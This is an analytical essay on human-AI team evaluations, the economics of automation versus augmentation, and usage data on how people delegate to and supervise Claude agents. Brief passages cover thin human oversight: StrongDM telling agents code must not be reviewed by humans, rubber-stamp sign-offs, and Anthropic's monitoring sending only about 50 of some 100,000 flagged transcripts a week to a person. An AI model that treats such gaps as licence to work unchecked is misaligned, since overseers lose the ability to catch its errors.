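In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose that researchers make more use of *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and a model solve a task together. They think this would shift development toward augmentation and let researchers test qualities like helpfulness directly.

The project's page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, sets out the scoring in economic terms. Let $K$ be the budget of tokens or computing power, $L$ the minutes of human time, and $Y$ the quality of the result. Each model $i$ then has a production function

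$$Y = f_i(K, L).$$

A solo evaluation measures only $f_i(K, 0)$, the model's performance without human help. A team evaluation also measures how well the person does alone, how well the two do together, and how much an extra minute of the person's time or an extra token from the model adds to their joint performance.

Suppose the manager scores hiring plans out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| | None of her time | 30 minutes of her time |
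|---|---|---|
| No model | no plan | 40 |
| Model A | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 |

Model A scores higher on the solo evaluation, but she should use Model B. Each minute she spends with B adds one point on average, compared with a sixth of a point for A. However, it makes more sense to compare models by the team's total score for the same budget than by how much the person adds. A model that scored 10 alone and 70 with her help would gain two points per minute, because she would be repairing its bad first draft.

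METR piloted a similar test in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The newer model was more helpful on this task, but participants didn't have to think about what the goal should be, and one pilot with two models can't establish a general rule.

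A good team score also doesn't show who made the decisions. If Model B chose the manager's priorities and she happened to like them, the plan would still score 80. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want researchers to measure the effect on the person as well as the quality of the work. They suggest testing participants' unassisted skill before and after they work with AI, recording how often participants are right to accept or override its suggestions, and asking them how much control they felt they had.

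Evaluations that ask people whether they felt in control should also record how often they overrode the model. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people could say they felt more in charge while checking less.

Both proposals face the objection that people are expensive, slow and inconsistent. To limit the cost, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Every model would take cheap solo tests, simulated users would help developers compare designs, and real participants would mainly test models close to release. They concede that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. In response to the concern about inconsistency, they point out that other sciences have long run experiments on people who differ. They also say researchers should first measure how skilled participants are at using AI, because differences in that skill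 could otherwise hide the differences between models.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose using existing channels to save money. Researchers could hire crowd workers, companies could compare models among their customers, and competitions could rank teams. Opening an existing benchmark to people would cost less than designing a new one. On their project page, they acknowledge that results with people are harder to reproduce and that many machine learning teams have little experience designing such experiments. The project's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

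### Whether the best worker is the best assistant

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether solo scores predict helpfulness on seven realistic work tasks. If they predicted it well, team evaluations would add little. Each model first did the task itself, then wrote guidance for a weaker model, which did the same task. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs with the sources hidden, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

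Models' rankings at doing the work and at assisting were only modestly correlated. The model that was best at doing the work was not the best assistant on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any assistant. On average, only one assistant's guidance was better than none.

The result is considerably limited because the worker was a model. A weak model may follow bad advice that an experienced employee would ignore, or lose track of its instructions in a long page of tips. A person might also get more from the same guidance, because people can ask what a sentence means and know things about the job that the assistant doesn't. The study shows that doing a task and giving useful written guidance on it are different skills, but not how much they differ when a person receives the help. The judges were also language models,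 which have their own biases.

*CentaurEval* used real people and 45 programming problems meant to require both a person and an AI. Luo and colleagues made the problems hard for an AI alone by making the requirements vague, putting information into diagrams or hiding rules in business logic, and hard for a person alone by adding tedious code and unfamiliar tools. They then kept only problems that a baseline model solved at most 5% of the time and other leading models at most 10%.

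The 45 participants were students and recent graduates in computing who regularly used coding agents. Each did two problems alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also ran Copilot without the participants, once with no help and once with a researcher who stepped in only when it got stuck.

| Who worked | Problems passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
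| Copilot alone | 0.7% | 60 minutes |
| Copilot, unstuck when necessary | 2.9% | 58 minutes |
| People alone | 18.9% | 53 minutes |
| People with Copilot | 31.1% | 47 minutes |

Failed attempts count as the full 60 minutes. People with Copilot have a statistically significant advantage over people alone, though it comes from only 11 more passes (28 versus 17, out of 90 attempts each). On the hardest problems, it comes from five more passes (seven versus two).

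Copilot's failure when working alone is less informative, because the researchers had excluded problems that models could solve. They selected their models in July 2025 and left out even GPT-5, so today's agents may well solve many of these problems without human help. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model. Because every team used the same model, *CentaurEval* can't show whether models that work better alone also make better partners. METR's pilot compares two partners, and its result suggests the opposite of *CentaurBench*'s.

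In *CentaurEval*, about half of the participants (51%) said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another core algorithm. Among the 15 who did best, 12 said they relied on it for strategy in this way. The pass rate counts this as successful teamwork, which is right for a programming problem with a known answer. If the manager took her company's strategy from a model in the same way, whether the teamwork was successful would depend on how carefully she had thought about the strategy.

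### Adding a simulated user

A benchmark can also use simulated users, which is cheaper than testing with real people. In one part of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer whose phone has stopped working. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or change its settings, so the agent has to give clear directions. The developers found that agents did considerably worse in this arrangement than when they controlled everything themselves, which suggests that an agent can know the fix and still be bad at explaining it to someone.

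The customer in such a test has a definite goal and mostly carries out the agent's instructions. A high score is useful evidence that an agent communicates well, but the agent makes the decisions.

Collaborative Gym, a research framework from Stanford, comes closer to the manager's situation. A person and an agent share a workspace for jobs like planning a trip or reviewing literature, and either can act or send a message without waiting for a turn. The framework also works with simulated users and evaluates the collaboration as well as the finished work. In its developers' tests with real users, collaborative agents usually beat fully autonomous ones. Those agents ran on models from 2024, so the size of that advantage is weak evidence of how agents on current models would compare.

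### The case for testing models alone

Tests of a model working alone are easy to repeat. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reran a test of 690 office tasks, involving calendars, email and customer records, on 24 models released between 2023 and 2026. In the original test, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43%. After corrections to the benchmark, the best completion rate has roughly doubled, and the cost of reaching a given completion rate has fallen a hundredfold since 2024. Repeating a study of people after two years is much harder, because the participants have learned to use AI.

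The difference in precision is also large. Researchers would need about 1,400 attempts with each assistant to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that brings people's pass rate on *CentaurEval* to 31% from one that brings it to 36%. At 47 minutes per attempt, that is nearly 1,100 hours of people's time for each assistant. They would need fewer attempts if every participant used both assistants, but still far more than the 90 that Luo and colleagues had.

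Solo tests of agents can be expensive, however. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that some cost over $1,000 for a single pass, and that one set of 242 evaluations cost $46,000. By comparison, the 1,100 hours would cost about $44,000 per assistant at $40 an hour. A company that spends heavily on solo testing could afford this for a major release, though not for every version it trains.

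Safety assessment needs solo tests for a different reason. METR prioritizes models whose time horizons are relevant to the risks of autonomous AI. Researchers testing whether an agent could carry out a long cyberattack without human direction have to leave people out, or they won't know whose skill produced the result. For the risk of misuse, Kulveit and colleagues note that tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons evaluate a human-AI team, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the danger. They want to keep solo tests and add team tests.

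A test of a model working alone can even serve workers, if its designers choose the tasks well. *JobBench* (2026) contains 130 tasks, from 35 occupations, that workers said they would like to delegate. It leaves out the decisions they would rather keep, so better scores would mean more automation of work that people want to hand over. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 on Claude Code, scored 45.9.

### Whether benchmarks lead or follow

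The critics' argument holds only if benchmarks cause developers to build autonomous models. Companies may instead want autonomous models because customers pay for them, and choose benchmarks to match. Most of the evidence fits both explanations.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out what should happen if a lab cares about its score. In a simplified version, the lab puts effort $a$ into one skill. The benchmark gives that skill a weight $v$, each unit of effort raises it by $\alpha$, and the effort costs $\tfrac{1}{2}ca^2$. The lab maximizes $v\alpha a - \tfrac{1}{2}ca^2$, so it chooses

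$$a = \frac{v\alpha}{c}.$$

If consulting the user has zero weight, the lab puts no effort into improving it, so it improves only if work on another skill happens to improve it too.

They also derive the weight that would be best for society. If $w$ is the skill's social value, $x = \alpha^2/c$ measures how easily the lab can improve it, $s$ is the noise in its measurement and $r$ is the lab's aversion to risk, then

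$$v^* = \frac{xw}{x + rs}.$$

This formula gives some support to both sides of the dispute over team evaluations, because it gives noisier results less weight but doesn't leave them out. For example, if $w$, $x$ and $r$ are all 1, a solo test with noise of 0.25 should get a weight of 0.8, and a team evaluation with noise of 1 should get a weight of 0.5.

Haupt and colleagues then used a survey of 1,500 workers to examine a standard set of test questions. The questions rarely involved the activities that workers most wanted AI to improve, which shows a mismatch between the test and workers' wishes under one definition of welfare. The finding doesn't show that this mismatch changed how labs trained their AI models, because Haupt and colleagues assume in their analysis that labs respond to scores.

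Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they compared 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks) with the jobs people do. The benchmarks focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere, according to the project's page, *AI Agents for Human Work*. Benchmarks don't follow the labor market, but they could follow the market for AI, since programmers adopted AI tools early, or reflect how easily a program can check code. The finding is also only about which jobs the benchmarks cover, and an agent could replace or assist people in any of them.

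OpenAI tuned the Codex prompt for "bias for action," which is more direct evidence that testing shapes behavior. But OpenAI presumably chose that quality because it thought programmers wanted it. If so, it was using the evaluation to make the product fit demand.

Models' progress at asking clarifying questions is evidence against a strong version of the critics' claim. GPT-5 and its contemporaries did well on the test by Sturgeon and colleagues, even though developers finished these models before the benchmark appeared. Developers may have used private tests of the same skill, but the lack of a prominent public score evidently didn't stop them from improving the skill.

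A company could test the claim by choosing the best of 20 versions of a model twice, once by each version's score working alone and once by the results of people working with it. It could then check whether the two winners differ in how they ask questions, explain their answers and defer to people. If the same version won both times, changing the benchmark would make little difference to which version the company chooses. The scores could still affect development earlier, when the company decides which abilities to train.

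## Commercial incentives to delegate whole tasks

Even a developer that can train a model to consult people well may find that customers would rather pay for finished work. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that technologists, businesses and governments have stronger incentives to automate what people already do than to help them do new things. Copying a human skill is a safe project for researchers because they already know the skill is possible. A business can use a machine for one step of a process and measure the savings without redesigning the rest. The US government taxes wages more heavily than capital, with top federal rates in 2021 of 37% on labor income and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson calls the result a trap because workers who are no longer needed lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the gains.

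### A cheap substitute or a better tool

In a hypothetical example, a company has 150 billing disputes to settle each month. An employee who costs $6,000 a month settles 100 of them, at $60 each. An AI tool that costs $500 a month would let her settle all 150, at about $43 each. An AI agent would settle all 150 without her, at $20 each. The agent would cost $3,000 a month, which is $3,500 less than the employee and her tool, even though the tool makes her 50% more productive.

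The difference is about $23 per dispute. Any one of the following would make the employee with the tool the better choice:

- The agent makes a serious mistake in 5% more of the disputes than she does, and each mistake costs the company more than $467.
- Someone like her has to check the agent's work, and checking takes more than 39% as long as settling a dispute unaided.
- Her handling of a dispute is worth at least $23 more to the company, perhaps because fewer customers leave.
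- The tool lets her settle more than 325 disputes a month, and the company has that many.

More disputes alone wouldn't change the choice, because the agent could settle those for $20 each too. For lower taxes on wages to change it, they would have to cut her monthly cost from $6,000 to $2,500.

In the same example, a seller might prefer to build the agent because the company would pay more for it. Without AI, the company would spend $9,000 on 150 disputes. It would pay up to $3,000 for a tool that lets one employee settle them all, and up to $9,000 for an agent that needs no employee. Competition pushes prices below these maximums, so the difference matters most to a seller without close rivals.

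The company doesn't count what the employee and her community lose if she can't find other work. Brynjolfsson's claim that the incentives are *excessive* rests largely on these losses. He also thinks businesses overlook the larger gains from doing something new. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of free time and cheap pottery but no modern medicine.

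### Old tasks and new ones

Automation doesn't have to shrink people's role in the economy as a whole. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the *displacement effect*), while new tasks that people do better than machines bring work back to people (the *reinstatement effect*). Suppose an economy has 100 tasks that each earn an equal share of income, and people do 60 of them. If machines take over ten, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 50%. If ten new human tasks then replace ten old ones that machines did, labor's share returns to 60%.

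Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened and productivity rose more slowly. Over a longer period, reinstatement has been large. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. The recent pace is harder to establish because estimates vary by method. By one method, 11.4% of work in 2000 was under titles added in the previous decade, while by another, new work made up 4.4% of the total that year.

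These figures count jobs, but a company can also take judgment away from workers without replacing them. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an uncertified person through each inspection and repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Another analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, asks for more information and recommends tests. A person still works on the aircraft in both cases, but only the second tool requires someone who knows enough to question its advice.

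According to Acemoglu and colleagues, leading AI firms expect higher returns from automating expertise than from making it more valuable. The Hamilton Project, which published their paper, calls the evidence for the industry's focus on automation anecdotal. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that the paper never makes clear what "pro-worker AI" is. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and undertested, and traces the incentives to economic arrangements much older than AI. The billing example supports the complaint about vagueness, because the $500 tool augments the employee who uses it, but a company with two such employees and 150 disputes could use it to dismiss one of them.

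### Seats, tokens and finished tasks

How a company charges for its AI affects which AI behavior earns it money. The company can charge per user (a *seat*), per token the model processes, or per task the AI finishes.

| Price per | If the customer halves its staff | If the agent works longer alone | If an employee takes over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Revenue halves | The seller's costs rise | Revenue stays the same |
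| Token | Revenue depends on how much work moves to the AI | Revenue rises | The agent stops using tokens |
| Finished task | Revenue stays the same or rises | The seller's costs rise | The seller may earn nothing |

Per-seat pricing gives the seller a reason to want many users, but not to leave decisions to them. The manager with the hiring plan pays the same monthly fee whether the model asks about her priorities or chooses them, and a quick plan may use less computing power than a long conversation. Under per-token pricing, the seller earns more from long runs without a person, but also from long conversations with one. It also sells more tokens when she sends a plan back for rewriting than when the first plan is right, though she may eventually switch suppliers.

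Charging for finished tasks can create the strongest push toward automation. Suppose a seller earns $1 for every support case its agent closes without an employee, and the agent closes 6,000 cases a month. If the agent started passing 1,000 of them to employees because they required a decision about company policy, the seller would lose $1,000 a month. A contract that also paid for cases the agent and an employee solved together would remove this penalty. Charging for finished tasks does benefit users in one way. The seller bears the cost of failed attempts, so it has a reason to let the agent ask a question that prevents one.

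Sellers can also earn a lot from customers that keep their staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set no limits on their use of AI tools. Spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Code changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the company spent more than ten times as much on tokens for each change.

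Sellers' marketing nevertheless tends to promote delegation. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* tells business leaders that the question is how to scale agents, not whether to adopt them. It reports that 80% of organizations already see measurable returns, based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, but Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that finding. Many customers did want to delegate, since automation made up 77% of businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025).

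### Human attention as a cost

An agent's work is cheap only if people don't have to spend long checking it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company and concluded that human attention now limits what its agents can accomplish. By August 2026, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. At that ratio, an employee who only supervised could spend ten minutes on each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced.

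Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. In a 100-minute session, doubling the agent's speed would save 10 minutes, while halving the wait would save 40. A company that wants work finished sooner therefore has a strong reason to make agents consult people less.

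An agent that needs a person's decision doesn't have to hold up the work, however. It can keep working while it waits, as GPT-6.2 can, or present the decision so that the person can make it quickly. The wait also matters little if the employee is doing more useful work in the meantime. Anthropic's employees have put effort into managing their agents better. Tasks such as monitoring agents and building tools to track them grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Hiring managers at the company now put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. At Anthropic, automating labor seems to have made judgment more valuable and attention scarcer.

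He and colleagues measured what happens when code output grows faster than the capacity to review it. In June 2025, the software company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only 50%, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

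| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This company handed AI much of the judgment about whether its code was acceptable. The models' training can't fully explain this shift, because the company had set a target that counted accepted code changes but not review quality. The shift wasn't clearly harmful. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't increase, though that measure can miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues, none of whom worked for the company, regard it as an unusually favorable place for AI, so other companies may gain less.

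According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some software developers see human code review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised productivity, while others want people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

### Where companies found value

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. It describes three patterns: automation directed by management, experiments by employees, and reorganizing work around AI. The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing work. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of the study, adds that tools quietly added to existing routines mostly brought almost no benefit.

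This fits Brynjolfsson's argument that Amazon gained far more by changing how people find and buy books than it could have by putting robot cashiers in bookstores. But reorganizing work doesn't necessarily augment employees, because a company can do it either to help them make better decisions or to reduce the number of employees it needs for making decisions.

Companies received most of the benefits. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the same study, reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Two-thirds of the companies hired less because of AI, though only two eliminated jobs outright through automation.

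Some of the time savings also came from shifting work to colleagues. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-written texts that heavy users send to other people, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. The recipients then have to work out what the texts mean.

Anthropic has an interest in these results. All the companies were its customers, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Businesses that had given up on Claude might have reported different results. The emphasis on reorganizing also benefits Anthropic as a seller, because it attributes disappointing results to the customer's organization instead of the product. Still, Anthropic published findings that reflect poorly on its product, including the drop in hiring.

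Reduced hiring could eventually make good judgment scarcer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, just as hiring managers were looking for more judgment. Judgment usually comes from experience, but Brynjolfsson points out that a company that trains people gets only part of the benefit, because they can leave for a competitor. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the training. Some law firms in Anthropic's interviews partly addressed this by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together.

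### Errors, liability and buyers who want control

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective at collaborating than at automating in many jobs, because a tool has to be nearly flawless to automate a task but not to help an expert with it. Claude's record in late 2025 gives this some support. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded at about 60% of API requests for tasks under an hour and about 45% for tasks over five hours. Anthropic economist Peter McCrory told Axios in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable.

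But an agent can fail often and still be cheaper than an employee. If the billing agent succeeded 60% of the time, and the company could spot failures for free and simply try again, each settled dispute would cost $20/0.6, or about $33, compared with $43 for the employee. At a 45% success rate, it would cost about $44, slightly more than the employee. The cost of finding mistakes therefore matters as much as the number of mistakes. The success rates also predate Claude Opus 4.5 and the large gains METR has measured since then, so errors probably prevent fewer jobs from being automated now than they did a year ago.

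Liability raises the cost of an agent's remaining mistakes. A company that must compensate customers for them will reach the $467 threshold sooner than one whose customers absorb the loss. Liability could encourage companies to have a person make the important decisions, but it could also lead them to add a person whose main job is to sign off. Like the approvals that Claude Code users gave with little thought, these sign-offs shift responsibility to a person without adding much judgment.

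Some buyers want control for its own sake, like the developers in online discussions who insist that people "own the merge button". Investors have backed AI companies founded on collaboration between people and AI, including Thinking Machines Lab and humans&. These companies could do well even if most customers prefer full automation, as long as enough buyers will pay more to keep making decisions themselves. In the billing example, the employee and her tool would have to be worth $23 more per dispute than the agent.

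## What usage records show about delegation

Customers choose how much work to hand over to AI, whatever companies would like to sell them. The Anthropic Economic Index has tracked those choices since February 2025 by classifying large samples of conversations with Claude. A language model assigns the labels and researchers see only aggregated results, which protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to find.

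### Five kinds of conversation

The Index sorts conversations into five patterns and groups them as automation or augmentation.

| Pattern | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as "translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then reacts to the result, such as "make it more casual" | Automation |
| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Augmentation |
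| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

The *automation share* is the proportion of conversations that follow either automation pattern. These labels are a better guide to who does the work than to who makes the decisions. Someone who asks for a more casual version of an email is judging whether the result is acceptable, but the Index counts the conversation as automation.

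The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the manager with the hiring plan asks Claude to explain which of their products companies like hers usually put first, then does whatever the explanation implies. The Index would probably count this as learning, and so as augmentation, even though Claude in effect set her priorities.

The records also end when the conversation does, so they don't show whether a manager then spent an hour rewriting the AI's plan or forwarded it unread.

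### The automation share since 2025

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) gives the automation share on Claude.ai, the chat product, as 43% in the first report. In September 2025 Anthropic put it at about 50%. It has since edged down to 48% in November 2025 and 47% in February 2026, based on the augmentation shares of 52% and 53% reported by the marketing news site PPC Land. Chat users didn't move steadily toward delegation over this period.

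The automation share is higher among businesses and developers who build Claude into their own software through its programming interface (API). It was 77% in the September 2025 report. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation in API traffic had since fallen sharply, but this may not mean that businesses were delegating less. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. As Claude Code's share of the traffic grew, the sample included more of these partial tasks, which don't necessarily show how the user delegated the whole job.

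Coding work has also been moving from Claude.ai to the API, so delegation could be rising overall even though its share in chat is flat. If each channel handled 100 conversations, with automation shares of 47% in chat and 77% in the API, the combined share would be 62%. Doubling the API traffic would raise the combined share to 67%, even if the share within each channel stayed the same.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. When the mix of uses shifts that much, a one-point change in the automation share is too small to interpret.

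People don't always do less when the AI does more. Anthropic's June 2026 report matched work conversations to the occupations whose workers normally do such tasks. In the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, and users also took 1.53 times as many turns. At least in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, people stayed more involved in the more valuable tasks.

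### Who leads in chat

Shao and colleagues at Stanford used Anthropic's data and classification tool to study 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. On their Human Agency Scale, the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. The AI acted alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%.

The Index had put automation at 47% on the same product less than three months earlier. People's habits are unlikely to have changed that much, so most of the difference between 47% and 18% probably comes from how the labels are defined. The user who wants a more casual email is in a feedback loop, which the Index counts as automation, but she is also directing the work, which could count as human-led on the Stanford scale.

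Delegation varied widely by task. The AI did most of the work in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations and 53.3% of those about converting documents between formats. The share was only 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 4.2% for fixing consumer hardware. Nearly every kind of task included conversations at every level of the scale, so the task alone didn't determine how much control people kept.

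The low figures for medical and hardware questions may make users look more independent than they are. Someone with a broken printer has to press the buttons because Claude can't, and she leads the conversation in that she asks the questions. But she may still do exactly what Claude tells her, much like the customers in τ²-bench.

Users became more active as the stakes rose. Conversations about tasks with no lasting consequences averaged 6.5 turns, while those about high-stakes tasks, such as legal filings that are hard to undo, averaged 12.4. The share of users who accepted the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. The share who substantially reworked it rose from 46% for the most trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more users focused on understanding the output (21%, compared with 11% one tier below).

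Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where mistakes do the most harm. That is possible, but a person about to sign a contract may be right to ask what a clause means before trying to rewrite it. The aggregated data don't show whether users in that position went on to make better decisions.

Just under half of the conversations in the study (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42.0% of these, or about 21% of all conversations, the user's request was too vague and the model misread it. A well-chosen clarifying question might have prevented some of these misreadings, although a user who can correct a draft in ten seconds may prefer that to answering a question.

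The 72% figure can't be generalized to all use of Claude because the sample excluded Claude Code and Cowork, the products people use when they want an agent to do a whole job. The labels may also be inaccurate, since a model assigned them and the researchers checked it on only ten public conversations per category. At first, the model's labels matched 56% of the researchers' own. The researchers then revised its instructions until all the labels matched. Because they used the same ten conversations to revise the instructions, the final match is weak evidence that the model labeled the other quarter of a million conversations accurately.

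### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers some of what the chat studies leave out. It uses Claude Code usage records from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked users by default to approve each action.

The median run, measured from when Claude started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than about 25 minutes at the start of October 2025, and by early January that threshold had passed 45 minutes. It fell somewhat afterwards, as the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

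Experienced users relied less on manual approval and interrupted Claude more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. If interruptions were independent, a four-turn session would include at least one 19% of the time for a new user and 31% of the time for an experienced one.

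Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support that. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 5% people changed the requirements partway through. But 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and stopping a program that hangs doesn't involve judging goals.

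Experience may not have caused these changes. The data covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also attempt harder work that needs more correction.

Claude also consulted people. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval for an action. Others were for more routine needs, such as a missing password.

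Anthropic states that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which is a clear case of a developer using training to discourage automation. The records don't show how strong the effect is, because there is no version of Claude without that training to compare against, and plan mode may account for some of the choices that Claude offered. Claude asked more questions on complex tasks, but this doesn't show that it asked them at the right moments.

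Agents run by API customers got less supervision on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some evidence of who made the important choices, which run lengths and approvals don't show. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also separated *planning* decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from *execution* decisions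 (which files to change, what code to write).

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Most of them were therefore delegating labor while keeping much of the judgment. Classifying the product only as heavily automated would leave this out.

The 70% figure is still less reassuring than it looks because it counts every planning decision equally. If the manager's plan involved ten decisions and Claude made three, she would match the average, but those three might be the layout, the length of the summary and which product comes first. The classifier also works from the transcript, so it may miss choices that Claude makes without mentioning them. If two products compete for the same engineers and Claude's plan doesn't say so, the choice between them may never be listed as a decision.

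Users who seemed to know more about a task delegated more work with each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference reflects what experts work on. Each step up the five-point expertise scale still went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert, after controlling for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model family. A long uninterrupted run can follow from a precise instruction, and isn't by itself a sign that the user has stopped thinking.

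Claude took the most actions per turn, about 16, when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. When a script starts a job overnight, for example, nobody is present to make planning decisions while it runs.

### Delegation inside AI companies

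Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on their own staff, who use newer tools more heavily than most customers do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

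Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. The figures come from about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from its internal records. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. This means a Claude model rated Claude's own role. The ratings also relied on what employees wrote down, so they would miss decisions made in unrecorded conversations.

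People also review little of what these agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination and sends the 50 or so highest-priority ones to a person. As with AI raters, people see only the cases that an automatic system selects.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues measured six agent hours per employee hour at Anthropic, but they counted different staff and kinds of use. Agents at OpenAI still needed steering on longer jobs. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

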